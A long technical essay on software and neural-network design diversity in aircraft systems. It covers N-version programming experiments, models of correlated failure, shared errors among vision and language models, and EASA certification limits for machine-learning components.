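Airlines bear part of the cost, since two types of computer require two sets of spares, test procedures and software updates. Any redundancy also adds parts that can break. At the invented rate of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour per lane, one of nine lanes would fail about every 1,100 flight hours. Boeing's design allows an airline to postpone many of these repairs. Bartley states that a 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes, if they are in different computers, and for one day with a whole computer failed. Traverse and colleagues note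 that three computers would meet the safety objectives for pitch control on the A340-600. Airbus fitted a fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one broken.

False disagreements between channels are harder to eliminate. Traverse and colleagues acknowledge that overly "talkative" monitoring burdens airlines and that fine-tuning the failure detection has been difficult. Dissimilar channels make this worse because they differ in rounding, filtering and response speed. If a second algorithm in the landing example raised the standard deviation between healthy channels from 1 metre to 2, the engineers would have to raise the threshold from 5 metres to 10 to keep the same false alarm rate. The aircraft would then have to land safely with an undetected error of up to 10 metres.

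## How much independence separate development delivers

Airbus uses four flight control programs instead of one because it expects different teams to make different mistakes. Multiplying the programs' failure probabilities requires a stronger condition, that the programs fail independently. Some early advocates of N-version programming assumed that keeping the teams apart would ensure independence. In the 1980s, researchers tested this assumption on real programs and worked out mathematically what separation can achieve.

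### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used a programming problem from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as two-dimensional points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the answers by rules that vary from case to case. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which is the launch decision.

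Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal from the same specification, which the researchers had improved after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the correction. Each finished version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version so that a common test would not filter out shared faults.

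They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's or if it stopped with an error. Each case represented an unusual radar event. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million cases would correspond to about twenty years of use.

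Six versions never failed, and the average version failed 702 times, or on 0.07% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases of shared failure. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

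The factor of ten between 1,255 and 126 understates the problem for a two-version system, because many of the 1,255 cases involved three or more failures. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two versions failed together about 13 times in the million cases, compared with 0.36 times if their failures had been independent. A system that needs only one of its two versions to be right would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single version, compared with about 1,900 times less often under independence.

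Individual pairs differed enormously, as these four show:

| Irvine version (failures) | Virginia version (failures) | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (427) | 7 (71) | 0.03 | 71 |
| 25 (97) | 3 (2,297) | 0.2 | 94 |
| 22 (9,656) | 3 (2,297) | 22 | 52 |
| 24 (260) | 3 (2,297) | 0.6 | 0 |

Version 12 would have been useless as a backup for version 7 because it failed every time version 7 did, whereas version 24 would have worked every time version 3 failed. Version 22 was the worst of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but pairing it with any of the nine Virginia versions would have cut that number to 52 or fewer. Diversity helps most when, as here, one program is unusually poor. However, a real project has only the versions it paid for and does not know which of these cases applies to them.

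### What caused the joint failures

The researchers found 45 faults, and their preliminary analysis indicated that about half involved two or more programs. In one program, an ordinary mistake, using i instead of j as an array index, caused 1,297 failures. Most of the shared faults were more obscure.

For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one version fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but those failures coincided on only eight cases.

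The same mistake can therefore produce mostly different failures. Some joint failures, however, came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, because the same awkward input led both programs to a faulty calculation. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) contains the full account of the faults.

Knight and Leveson did not think a defect in the specification caused any of the shared faults. Habits picked up at one university cannot alone explain them either, because every shared fault involved versions from both universities. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

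### Objections and the reply

Nearly all the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed far less often than those in earlier UCLA work. In Kelly's experiment there, the average version failed on 27% of inputs, although they conceded that his inputs may have been deliberately difficult. They also cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults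 that caused joint failures. Test designers may overlook the same cases as the programmers. These replies rebut the charge that the programs were poor, but they do not establish how often programs from an industrial process would fail together, and nobody had data on that.

Avizienis and Lyu pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams each used a different programming language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found 11 more afterwards, with only one pair of identical faults in each group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the published results did not include a test of independence. The specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ.

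Joseph objected to the definition of failure because, if two of three versions give different wrong answers, a vote finds no majority and does not pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which gives no result has still failed. Joseph's objection is fair for aircraft, where integrity and availability are distinct, but it matters little in this experiment because two programs that are both wrong about a yes-or-no result necessarily agree. When the researchers repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, nothing changed. The objection would matter more for landing guidance, where two wrong sideways positions could differ by several metres and a comparison could detect the disagreement.

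Critics also objected that the programs were small (327 to 1,004 lines) and that students wrote them. The rival experiments used students too, and one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. They claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they tested, and these objections do not refute that claim.

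### Later experiments

A NASA team led by David Eckhardt ran the main replication, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions from one specification, and the team ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team included Kelly and used a development method close to the one the UCLA group favoured, and it too rejected independence. Systems of three voting versions still did much better than single ones:

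| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one version | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure rate of three versions with voting | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Improvement | About 17 times | 30 times |

For the 27 launch interceptor programs, independence would have given a three-version failure rate of about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times.

In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of, sometimes much more so. However, some three-version systems in the launch interceptor data were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The review also describes a 1985 experiment with professional programmers, in which a second version took over when a check rejected the first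 version's output. This masked about 70% of the failures.

Experiments with many versions of a program used to be too expensive to repeat often. Large language models now make versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. It appeared six months before Knight and Leveson first presented their results.

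A team could write many different programs from a given specification, each with some probability. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this distribution fails on input x. Littlewood and colleagues later called θ the difficulty function. It is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones. Its average over the inputs that occur in service, E[θ], is the failure probability of a typical program.

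Now let two teams work in complete isolation. Their programs are two separate draws from the population, so on any particular input x

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

Nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure in service is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two failure probabilities, which engineers would use for independent channels. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and programs from isolated teams fail together more often on average than independent programs would.

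Suppose two teams write separate programs that turn the landing aid's radio beam into a sideways position. On 99% of landings the beam is clean. On the other 1%, a large aircraft taxiing near the transmitter reflects it, and many programs mishandle the reflection. With invented failure probabilities, the results are:

| | Clean beam | Reflected beam | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of landings | 99% | 1% | 100% |
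| One program fails (θ) | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Both programs fail (θ²) | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Both programs fail together about 83 times as often as the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ an analyst would predict by squaring the overall failure rate of 0.0011. Within each type of landing the programs fail independently, but their failures are dependent when the type of the next landing is unknown. About 91% of a program's failures happen with a reflected beam, so if one program has failed, the beam is probably reflected. The chance that the other has failed too is then about 9%, rather than the overall 0.11%.

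In this example, extra work would help most on reflected beams. If each team halved its failure probability there, the joint probability of failure would fall to about a quarter of its original value, whereas removing every failure on clean beams would hardly change it.

Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. With three such programs and a majority vote, the system fails on 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of landings, which is only four times less often than one program, whereas independent failures would make it about 300 times less often. Eckhardt and Lee give a case in which a typical program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a majority vote must fail with probability below 10⁻⁹. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but with the uneven difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen. On inputs where more than half of all possible programs fail, the majority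 is likely to be wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong vote more likely.

The model describes the average over all pairs of versions that teams might produce, so a particular pair can do better, as versions 3 and 24 did in the experiment. It also assumes that teams work in perfect isolation, but real teams use the same textbooks and receive the same corrections to the specification, which may add further dependence or occasionally remove a shared mistake.

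Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument about varying difficulty from software to redundant hardware in an environment that is sometimes harsher than usual. The A321's angle-of-attack sensors met such conditions when the aircraft climbed from rain into freezing air. The argument doesn't depend on people writing the programs, so it also covers trained networks that are more likely to err on the same images.

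### Forcing the versions to differ

Both teams in this model draw from the same population because nothing makes them work differently. A manager could instead require different languages, algorithms or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

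P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If each method is weak where the other is strong, the covariance is negative, and two programs, one built with each method, fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the landing example, suppose method B also has a failure probability of 0.1 on 1% of landings and 0.0001 on the rest, but its difficult landings are not necessarily the ones with a reflected beam. The probability that both methods fail on the same landing then depends on how much their difficult landings overlap.

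| Share of A's hard landings that are also hard for B | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 83 times higher |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 times higher |
| 1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Equal |
| None | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | About 6 times lower |

Each program has the same overall failure probability in every row, so testing the programs separately would not show which row applies. To claim independence, a developer has to show that at most one in a hundred of the landings that are hard for A is also hard for B.

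To calculate the covariance directly, the developer would need to know how often each kind of input occurs in service and how likely each method is to produce a program that fails on it. Estimating that likelihood requires many programs written by each method, and a project normally has only one of each. Littlewood and colleagues add that if developers know a method's weaknesses at all, they usually know them as the mistakes people make with it. How often those mistakes cause failures depends on the inputs. Miller and Littlewood did find a negative correlation in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, and the review calls the case contrived. In the launch interceptor data, the correlation was positive.

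Even without these figures, the model supports choosing different methods. If two methods are equally good on average, and one working version is enough, a pair of programs written by different methods should do at least as well as a pair written by the same method. But if the second method is chosen for being unusual, it may produce such poor programs that the mixed pair fails more often than two programs written by the better method. The advice also may not apply to a two-out-of-three vote, since Littlewood and colleagues describe theoretical cases where mixing methods makes such a system worse.

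Using different functions, instead of different programs for one function, does not remove the risk of correlated failure. The review treats functional diversity as a kind of forced difference and calls for positive evidence of low correlation here too. The beam function and the satellite cross-check rely on different physical signals, so there is good reason to expect their sensors to fail separately. The difference in signals is weaker evidence that the two programs don't contain mistakes that take effect on the same landing.

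### What a manufacturer can claim

If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, an assessor cannot assume that both will fail together only once in a million without evidence about that pair. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need, and that the arguments from judgement are too weak to treat independence as an axiom. For less demanding requirements, an assessor can estimate the joint failure rate by testing the pair.

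Diversity is therefore an additional protection whose benefit is not quantified. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft did not rely on it. Up to 2001, no one had reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse software. That record is weak evidence that diversity helps, because single versions developed to the same standard might have done as well. Versions did disagree in service, but a disagreement does not prove that diversity caught a software fault, since it might also come from a temporary hardware fault or occur between two correct versions.

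Since the benefit of separate development is uncertain, a manufacturer may reasonably spend the money elsewhere. Boeing decided against separate programs for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. A second version is easier to justify when a project has already done everything practical to improve a single one. If the budget is limited, the manufacturer has to weigh a second version against better testing of one program, and the experiments do not show which would do more good.

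A manufacturer that does use two versions can look for inputs that are hard for both, instead of relying on the teams to differ by chance. Knight and Leveson suggested developing a software equivalent of the methods hardware engineers use to find common failure modes. In the landing example, a strong crosswind is worth examining because the aircraft approaches with its nose turned into the wind, perhaps by 10 degrees. At that angle, an antenna 20 metres ahead of the main wheels is about 3.5 metres to one side of them. The beam function and the cross-check must each correct for their own antenna's offset. If both programmers got the direction of the correction wrong, the errors would appear on the same landings, so the engineers should test the two functions together in a crosswind from each side.

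## Dissimilar learned components and their shared errors

Suppose the example airliner carries a second neural network that estimates the same position as the first, and a comparator disconnects the automatic landing when the two estimates differ. The engineers have to look for mistakes that both networks make, but they have no list of the mistakes that either one makes. With hand-written software, an engineer who suspects that two programmers both reversed the crosswind correction can name that mistake and write a test for it.

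### Why nobody can list a network's failure modes

An engineer can ask of each requirement in a conventional program what happens if the code for it is wrong, but can't do the same for a network because no weight belongs to a particular requirement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance of a network is therefore often reduced to testing it on data held back from training.

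The requirements for a learned component are themselves hard to state precisely. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) use pedestrian detection as an example in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out wheelchair users, and "person" is too vague to specify what a detector should find in an image. They conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification. If no training image for the landing network shows snow over the runway edge, a requirement is missing, but a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not notice.

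A frozen network repeats an error whenever it receives the same image, but its errors are scattered over an enormous number of possible images, and a slightly different shadow may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Even models that choose their answers partly at random often repeat their errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which six vision-language models each did a path-following task three times, answering with a sequence of colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

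Input conditions can also change after testing, as when a lens gets dirty or an airport installs new lights. In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues examine a theorem that limits how far the error rate in operation can exceed the rate on the training data. For a deep network of moderate complexity, they calculate that narrowing the gap to 10⁻⁵ would take about 10¹⁵ training samples, which a camera taking 20 images per second would need 1.6 million years to collect. Researchers have proved tighter limits for some cases, but Delseny and colleagues still treat the link between test results and operation as an open question.

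Since the engineers cannot compare two lists of failure modes, they compare how the two networks came into being.

### What two networks may share

Delseny and colleagues list five ways learned components can differ and the faults each difference addresses. The right-hand column below adds what the two landing networks might still have in common.

| What differs | Faults it addresses | What the landing networks may still share |
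|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Corrupted or noisy training data | Labelling rules, and scenes missing from both datasets |
| Kind of model | Weaknesses specific to one kind of model | The training objective |
| Implementation (software framework) | Faults in a development framework | A mathematical library beneath both frameworks |
| Inputs (sensor chains) | Local weaknesses of a component | Weather that affects both sensors |
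| Hardware | Hardware failures | Power and cooling |

Each difference therefore addresses a particular question in the common mode analysis. Running the networks on different chips, for example, does not help if neither has learned to recognise snow. The white paper does not claim that the five differences together are enough, and it describes estimating how far dissimilar models prevent common failures as "clearly a challenge".

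Dissimilar networks can share errors that come from their labels. Suppose the annotators mark the edge of the cleared snow as the edge of the runway. Both networks learn to do the same, and if the test images are labeled by the same rule, both networks pass because the test scores the mistake as correct. A second group of annotators would repeat the mistake if they followed the same instructions. The engineers could find it by comparing the networks' estimates with positions from a surveyed runway and a precise satellite receiver, which need no annotators.

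Networks of different designs can make the same error if the same scenes are missing from their training data. For example, a network may learn to judge height from how wide the runway looks. If two teams train their networks only on footage of runways 45 metres wide, both networks may overestimate the aircraft's height above a runway 30 metres wide, because it looks like a wider runway seen from higher up.

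Developers also often start from pretrained weights, taken from a network that someone else trained on a large general collection of images. Two teams that adapt the same weights inherit the same basis for interpreting an image, even if their own data and code have nothing in common. Using the same training objective can also lead to shared errors. If both teams train for the smallest average error, both networks may make large errors on rare snowy approaches in exchange for slightly smaller errors on common clear ones.

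Two networks that do the same job share an operational design domain almost by definition. If the domain's description omits low sun reflecting off a wet runway, neither team will collect such images. Two networks that implement one function can therefore have item development independence at best. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, make a similar distinction for cars. They use function-level diversity to mean different kinds of input and different intended functions, and design-level diversity to mean different models, training data and teams. They suggest that wrong outputs from three or more redundant networks might need no further protection, provided the networks work independently. But the only way they know to lower a component's required integrity after the hazard analysis is to apply the decomposition rules in the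 automotive standard ISO 26262.

Using different training data alone may gain very little. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment that split 60,000 training images into two halves and trained the same network on each. For one type of network, the two trained copies recognized 99.42% and 99.56% of images correctly, and combining them raised this to 99.57%. A single network trained on all the images reached 99.58%. Splitting the data made each network slightly less accurate, and combining the networks only made up for that loss.

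### The runway sign classifier

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) worked through much of a certification argument for a pair of dissimilar networks. Their system uses a forward-facing camera to find and read airport signs while an aircraft taxis. Their earlier version, at level D, only informs the pilots. The new version, which they place at level C, can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. They left a version for fully autonomous taxiing, at level A or B, for later.

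Eight requirements cover the architecture. They call for two networks, a monitor that compares them, and differences in network type, datasets, programming language, electronic hardware, developers and verifiers. The study implemented most of these requirements.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
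| Core | DarkNet-19, 19 layers | ResNet50, 50 layers |
| Tools | MATLAB | Python and its torchvision package |
| Training images | FlightGear flight simulator | X-Plane flight simulator |
| Developer | One person | Another person |

The developers kept the two sets of images in separate repositories to prevent leaks between them, but both sets had to meet the same data requirements. These specify three airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), four kinds of weather, four times of day, distances of 10 to 16 metres, and ranges for the camera's height and sideways offset. A table that traces images to requirements lists 552 images by time of day, and only 48 in snow. If a real sign differs from those at the three airports, neither network was trained on one like it. Both networks also receive images from the same camera, and the study did not cover the camera or the processing of its video.

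#### The divergence between the networks

Each network draws a box around a sign and names its class. The monitor passes on the first network's output if both networks name the same class and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by intersection over union, which is the area common to both boxes divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

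On test images from FlightGear, the scores averaged 0.66 and followed a beta distribution (which describes values between 0 and 1) with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for scores confined to that range. The fitted distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.15.

Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. For two boxes of the same size, a score of 0.32 means one sits about half a box-width to the side of the other. That may be enough to decide whether a sign is present. But they chose the threshold to keep the networks from disagreeing often enough to be a nuisance, not to keep errors within what the aircraft can tolerate.

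#### The route to level C

The assignment table allows two independent members at level D for a major failure condition. Dmitriev and colleagues use this option for the networks and keep the overall system at level C. They go through 23 software objectives that level C adds. They report meeting 14 directly and covering 4, which concern tests of the executable code, by testing the network model instead. They justify the other 5 through the architecture, including tracing the network's detailed behaviour to requirements and measuring how fully tests cover that behaviour.

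The claim of independence therefore lowers the assurance level required of each network and replaces evidence that nobody knows how to produce for a network. Because it is used for both purposes, the claim needs strong support. Whether an authority would give credit for this is a separate question.

The evidence does not show that the two networks err independently. Overlap between their boxes measures how far the outputs differ, not whether either is right. The networks can draw different boxes and both misread the sign, or both miss it. Dmitriev and colleagues write that the distribution of divergence fits the dissimilar design, but two networks that fail on exactly the same inputs could produce the same distribution. Some of the divergence may also come from testing the second network, which was trained on X-Plane, with images from the other simulator.

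Showing that the errors are independent would require comparing both networks' outputs with the correct answers and counting the images on which both were wrong. The study reports no such count. Its second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, and a test that produces few errors cannot show whether errors coincide. The study demonstrates carefully separated development and a working comparator, but it does not establish the joint failure probability.

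### Counting errors on the same images

Counting how often two networks agree is a misleading measure of shared errors, because two good networks agree most of the time even if their errors are independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 90.25% of images and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

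Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Independent errors give κ = 0, and errors on exactly the same images give κ = 1. If both networks have the same error rate e, the definition can be rearranged into the quantity that a safety assessor needs:

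P(B wrong given A wrong) = κ + (1 − κ) × e.

When errors are rare, κ nearly equals the chance that the second network fails when the first does. The earlier limit of one shared failure in 11,000, for a pair of channels that must reach 10⁻⁹, corresponds to a κ of about 0.00009.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, all trained on the same public collection of photographs. On line drawings made from photographs, the highest κ was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from different design families. If each had an error rate of 5%, the second would be wrong on about 80% of the images that the first got wrong. The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other, and Geirhos and colleagues warned that ensembles of such networks might be less effective than hoped.

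The experiment used only 160 line drawings, so two independent networks could reach a κ of about 0.15 by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines this kind of uncertainty. The drawings were also deliberately unlike the training photographs, so the value of 0.793 is not an estimate for a landing network in ordinary weather. It does show that networks with different designs can still share most of their errors.

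#### When both are wrong, do they agree?

A comparator catches two wrong positions if they are far enough apart. The chance of an undetected wrong output is therefore a product of three factors:

P(A wrong) × P(B wrong given A wrong) × P(the two answers match, given that both are wrong).

Error consistency bears only on the middle factor. The largest studies of the last one concern language models, where it is easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of results:

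| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, matched more often, but these effects were modest. On the Hugging Face data, each added about 7 percentage points to a baseline of about 40%, so choosing models from different companies and with different architectures would have left most of the agreement in place. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often.

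Shared ancestry had a larger effect in one case, where a text model and a text-and-image model, apparently built on a related base, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Another pair, from different companies, matched on 99.87% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. An assessor of two landing networks would have reason to ask where each supplier's pretrained weights came from, rather than assume that networks from different companies are independent.

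In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Their measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing only models from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. Their preliminary analysis suggests that switching to another architecture may not make mistakes less alike.

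Matching errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which one.

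These percentages should not be used in an aircraft fault tree, because language models differ from landing networks in both their training data and their outputs. Language models learn from large bodies of text that overlap in ways outsiders cannot check, whereas the developer of a landing network can choose and record every image. A multiple-choice question also has only a few wrong answers, while an estimate of sideways position can be wrong by any distance. Two landing networks should therefore match by accident less often, but a shared cause can still produce similar errors. For example, if both mistake a snowbank for the runway edge, both estimates shift to the same side by a similar amount. The trend with accuracy is the most troubling result for aviation, because a landing network must be very accurate to be considered at all, and the few errors that two such networks still make cannot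 be assumed to be independent.

### What diversity gained in a vision system

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, provide evidence from a case closer to the landing camera. They collected 2,000 images from each of five cameras in a driving simulator and ran seven object detectors on the images from the central camera. The simulator provided the true position of every object, so they could count missed objects and false detections. For every pair of detectors, they calculated the share of objects that both got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong.

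These two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' individual error rates. That sum determines the highest rate at which both detectors could err together if their errors were independent. The table shows this maximum for five of the 21 pairs.

| Pair | Both wrong | Highest value under independence | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 36% |
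| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 3.0% | 45% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 8.7% | 2.8% | 51% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 77% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 15.8% | 5.2% | 69% |

The choice of detectors to pair matters. Two versions of YOLO shared about three-quarters of their errors, while FCOS and SSD shared about a third. FCOS and SSD had the lowest joint error rate of all 21 pairs, but even they failed together almost twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), that model shows that independence "cannot be assumed as a matter of principle".

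Larger sets of detectors had fewer shared errors. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects. With a second, different detector, both were wrong on 9.6%, and with five detectors, all were wrong on 4.4%. But five independent detectors with YOLOv8n's error rate would all have been wrong on only about 0.03%.

Extra cameras were less effective than a different detector. Nagao and Machida also kept YOLOv8n and gave it the views from all five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre. It got 9.7% of objects wrong in every view. Four additional cameras therefore reduced shared errors as much as one different detector on the original camera.

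A lower joint error rate does not guarantee a better final output. The best single detector had a mean average precision (a standard detector score from 0 to 1) of 0.588, and a vote of four detectors reached 0.609. With five cameras, the vote scored 0.374, below the 0.522 of the central camera alone. This comparison puts the outer cameras at a disadvantage because they are scored against what is visible from the central one.

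A comparing pair makes better use of diversity than a vote, but it reduces availability. Exactly one of FCOS and SSD was wrong on 25% of objects, compared with 9% for the two versions of YOLO. FCOS and SSD, the pair that protects best against shared errors, would therefore have disagreed nearly three times as often.

These results apply to the landing camera better than those from language models, because they concern vision and count errors against the truth. However, they come from one simulated town and small detectors that miss many objects. A runway on final approach is a single large object, and the network must measure its position, not just find it. The landing system's error rates would also have to be thousands of times lower, and the fraction of errors that are shared could be higher at that level if only the hardest images still caused errors. A developer could apply the same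 method to recorded approaches, counting those on which both position estimates are too far off but close enough to each other to pass the comparator.

#### Different ways of sensing

Comparisons with people give a rough indication of how much a different way of seeing can change the errors. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues measured a κ of 0.711 between two networks with different structures, but only 0.068 between one of them and human observers. *LAION-C* (2025) reports less separation, with κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models on another set of distorted images. Network families may also differ more from one another in unfamiliar conditions. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that, on images far from the training data, families varied more in how closely their errors matched people's,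 but it did not compare the families directly with one another.

For an aircraft, the more practical step is to use sensors that rely on different physical signals. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system that uses a camera alongside satellite navigation and the radio beam. Snow on the runway markings does not alter a satellite signal, and a wrong label in the camera's training data cannot affect a radio receiver. Because the argument for independence rests on known physical causes, engineers can check it one cause at a time, which they cannot do for two networks that process the same image.

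They still have to look for conditions that disturb both signals. For example, a taxiing aircraft that reflects the radio beam may also hide part of the runway edge from the camera.

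## What aviation authorities accept for learned components

Under the general assignment table, a part can be developed at a lower assurance level if it is paired with an independent part. EASA currently prevents manufacturers from making much use of this rule to pair two neural networks and develop both at a moderate level. It accepts learned components only up to level C, and it does not let applicants lower the level of the items inside one. The industry standard in preparation also covers learned components only up to level C.

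### The two limits

EASA set its limits in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The limits apply to the AI/ML constituent, which is EASA's term for one or more models and their data processing when they are assured as a unit. For the landing camera, the constituent would contain the frozen network and the code that crops and scales each image.

An applicant allocates assurance levels using ARP4754B and ARP4761, as for any other system, down to the constituent. EASA then adds two limits:

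- It will initially accept only constituents that contain no item at level A or B.
- "No assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents."

Each constituent of a system may still have a different level. EASA attributes the limits to a lack of operating experience and of agreed ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

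The limits cover every item in the constituent, including ordinary code. A level A monitor therefore has to be outside the constituent that contains the network, because EASA would not accept a constituent with a level A item in it.

SAE and EUROCAE are jointly preparing the standard, which is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes Draft 7. The draft covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and that do not keep learning in use. The landing network meets both conditions.

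The two documents agree for aircraft but not for ground-based air traffic systems, which have their own assurance scales. Level 1 is the strictest on both ground scales.

| Highest level accepted for a learned component | EASA, Issue 02 | ED-324/ARP6983, Draft 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft items (IDAL) | C | C |
| Ground software, SWAL scale | SWAL 3 | SWAL 2 |
| Ground software, AL scale | AL 4 | AL 3 |

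A supplier could therefore develop a learned tool for air traffic controllers at SWAL 2 and follow the draft standard completely, and the tool would still fall outside what EASA accepts.

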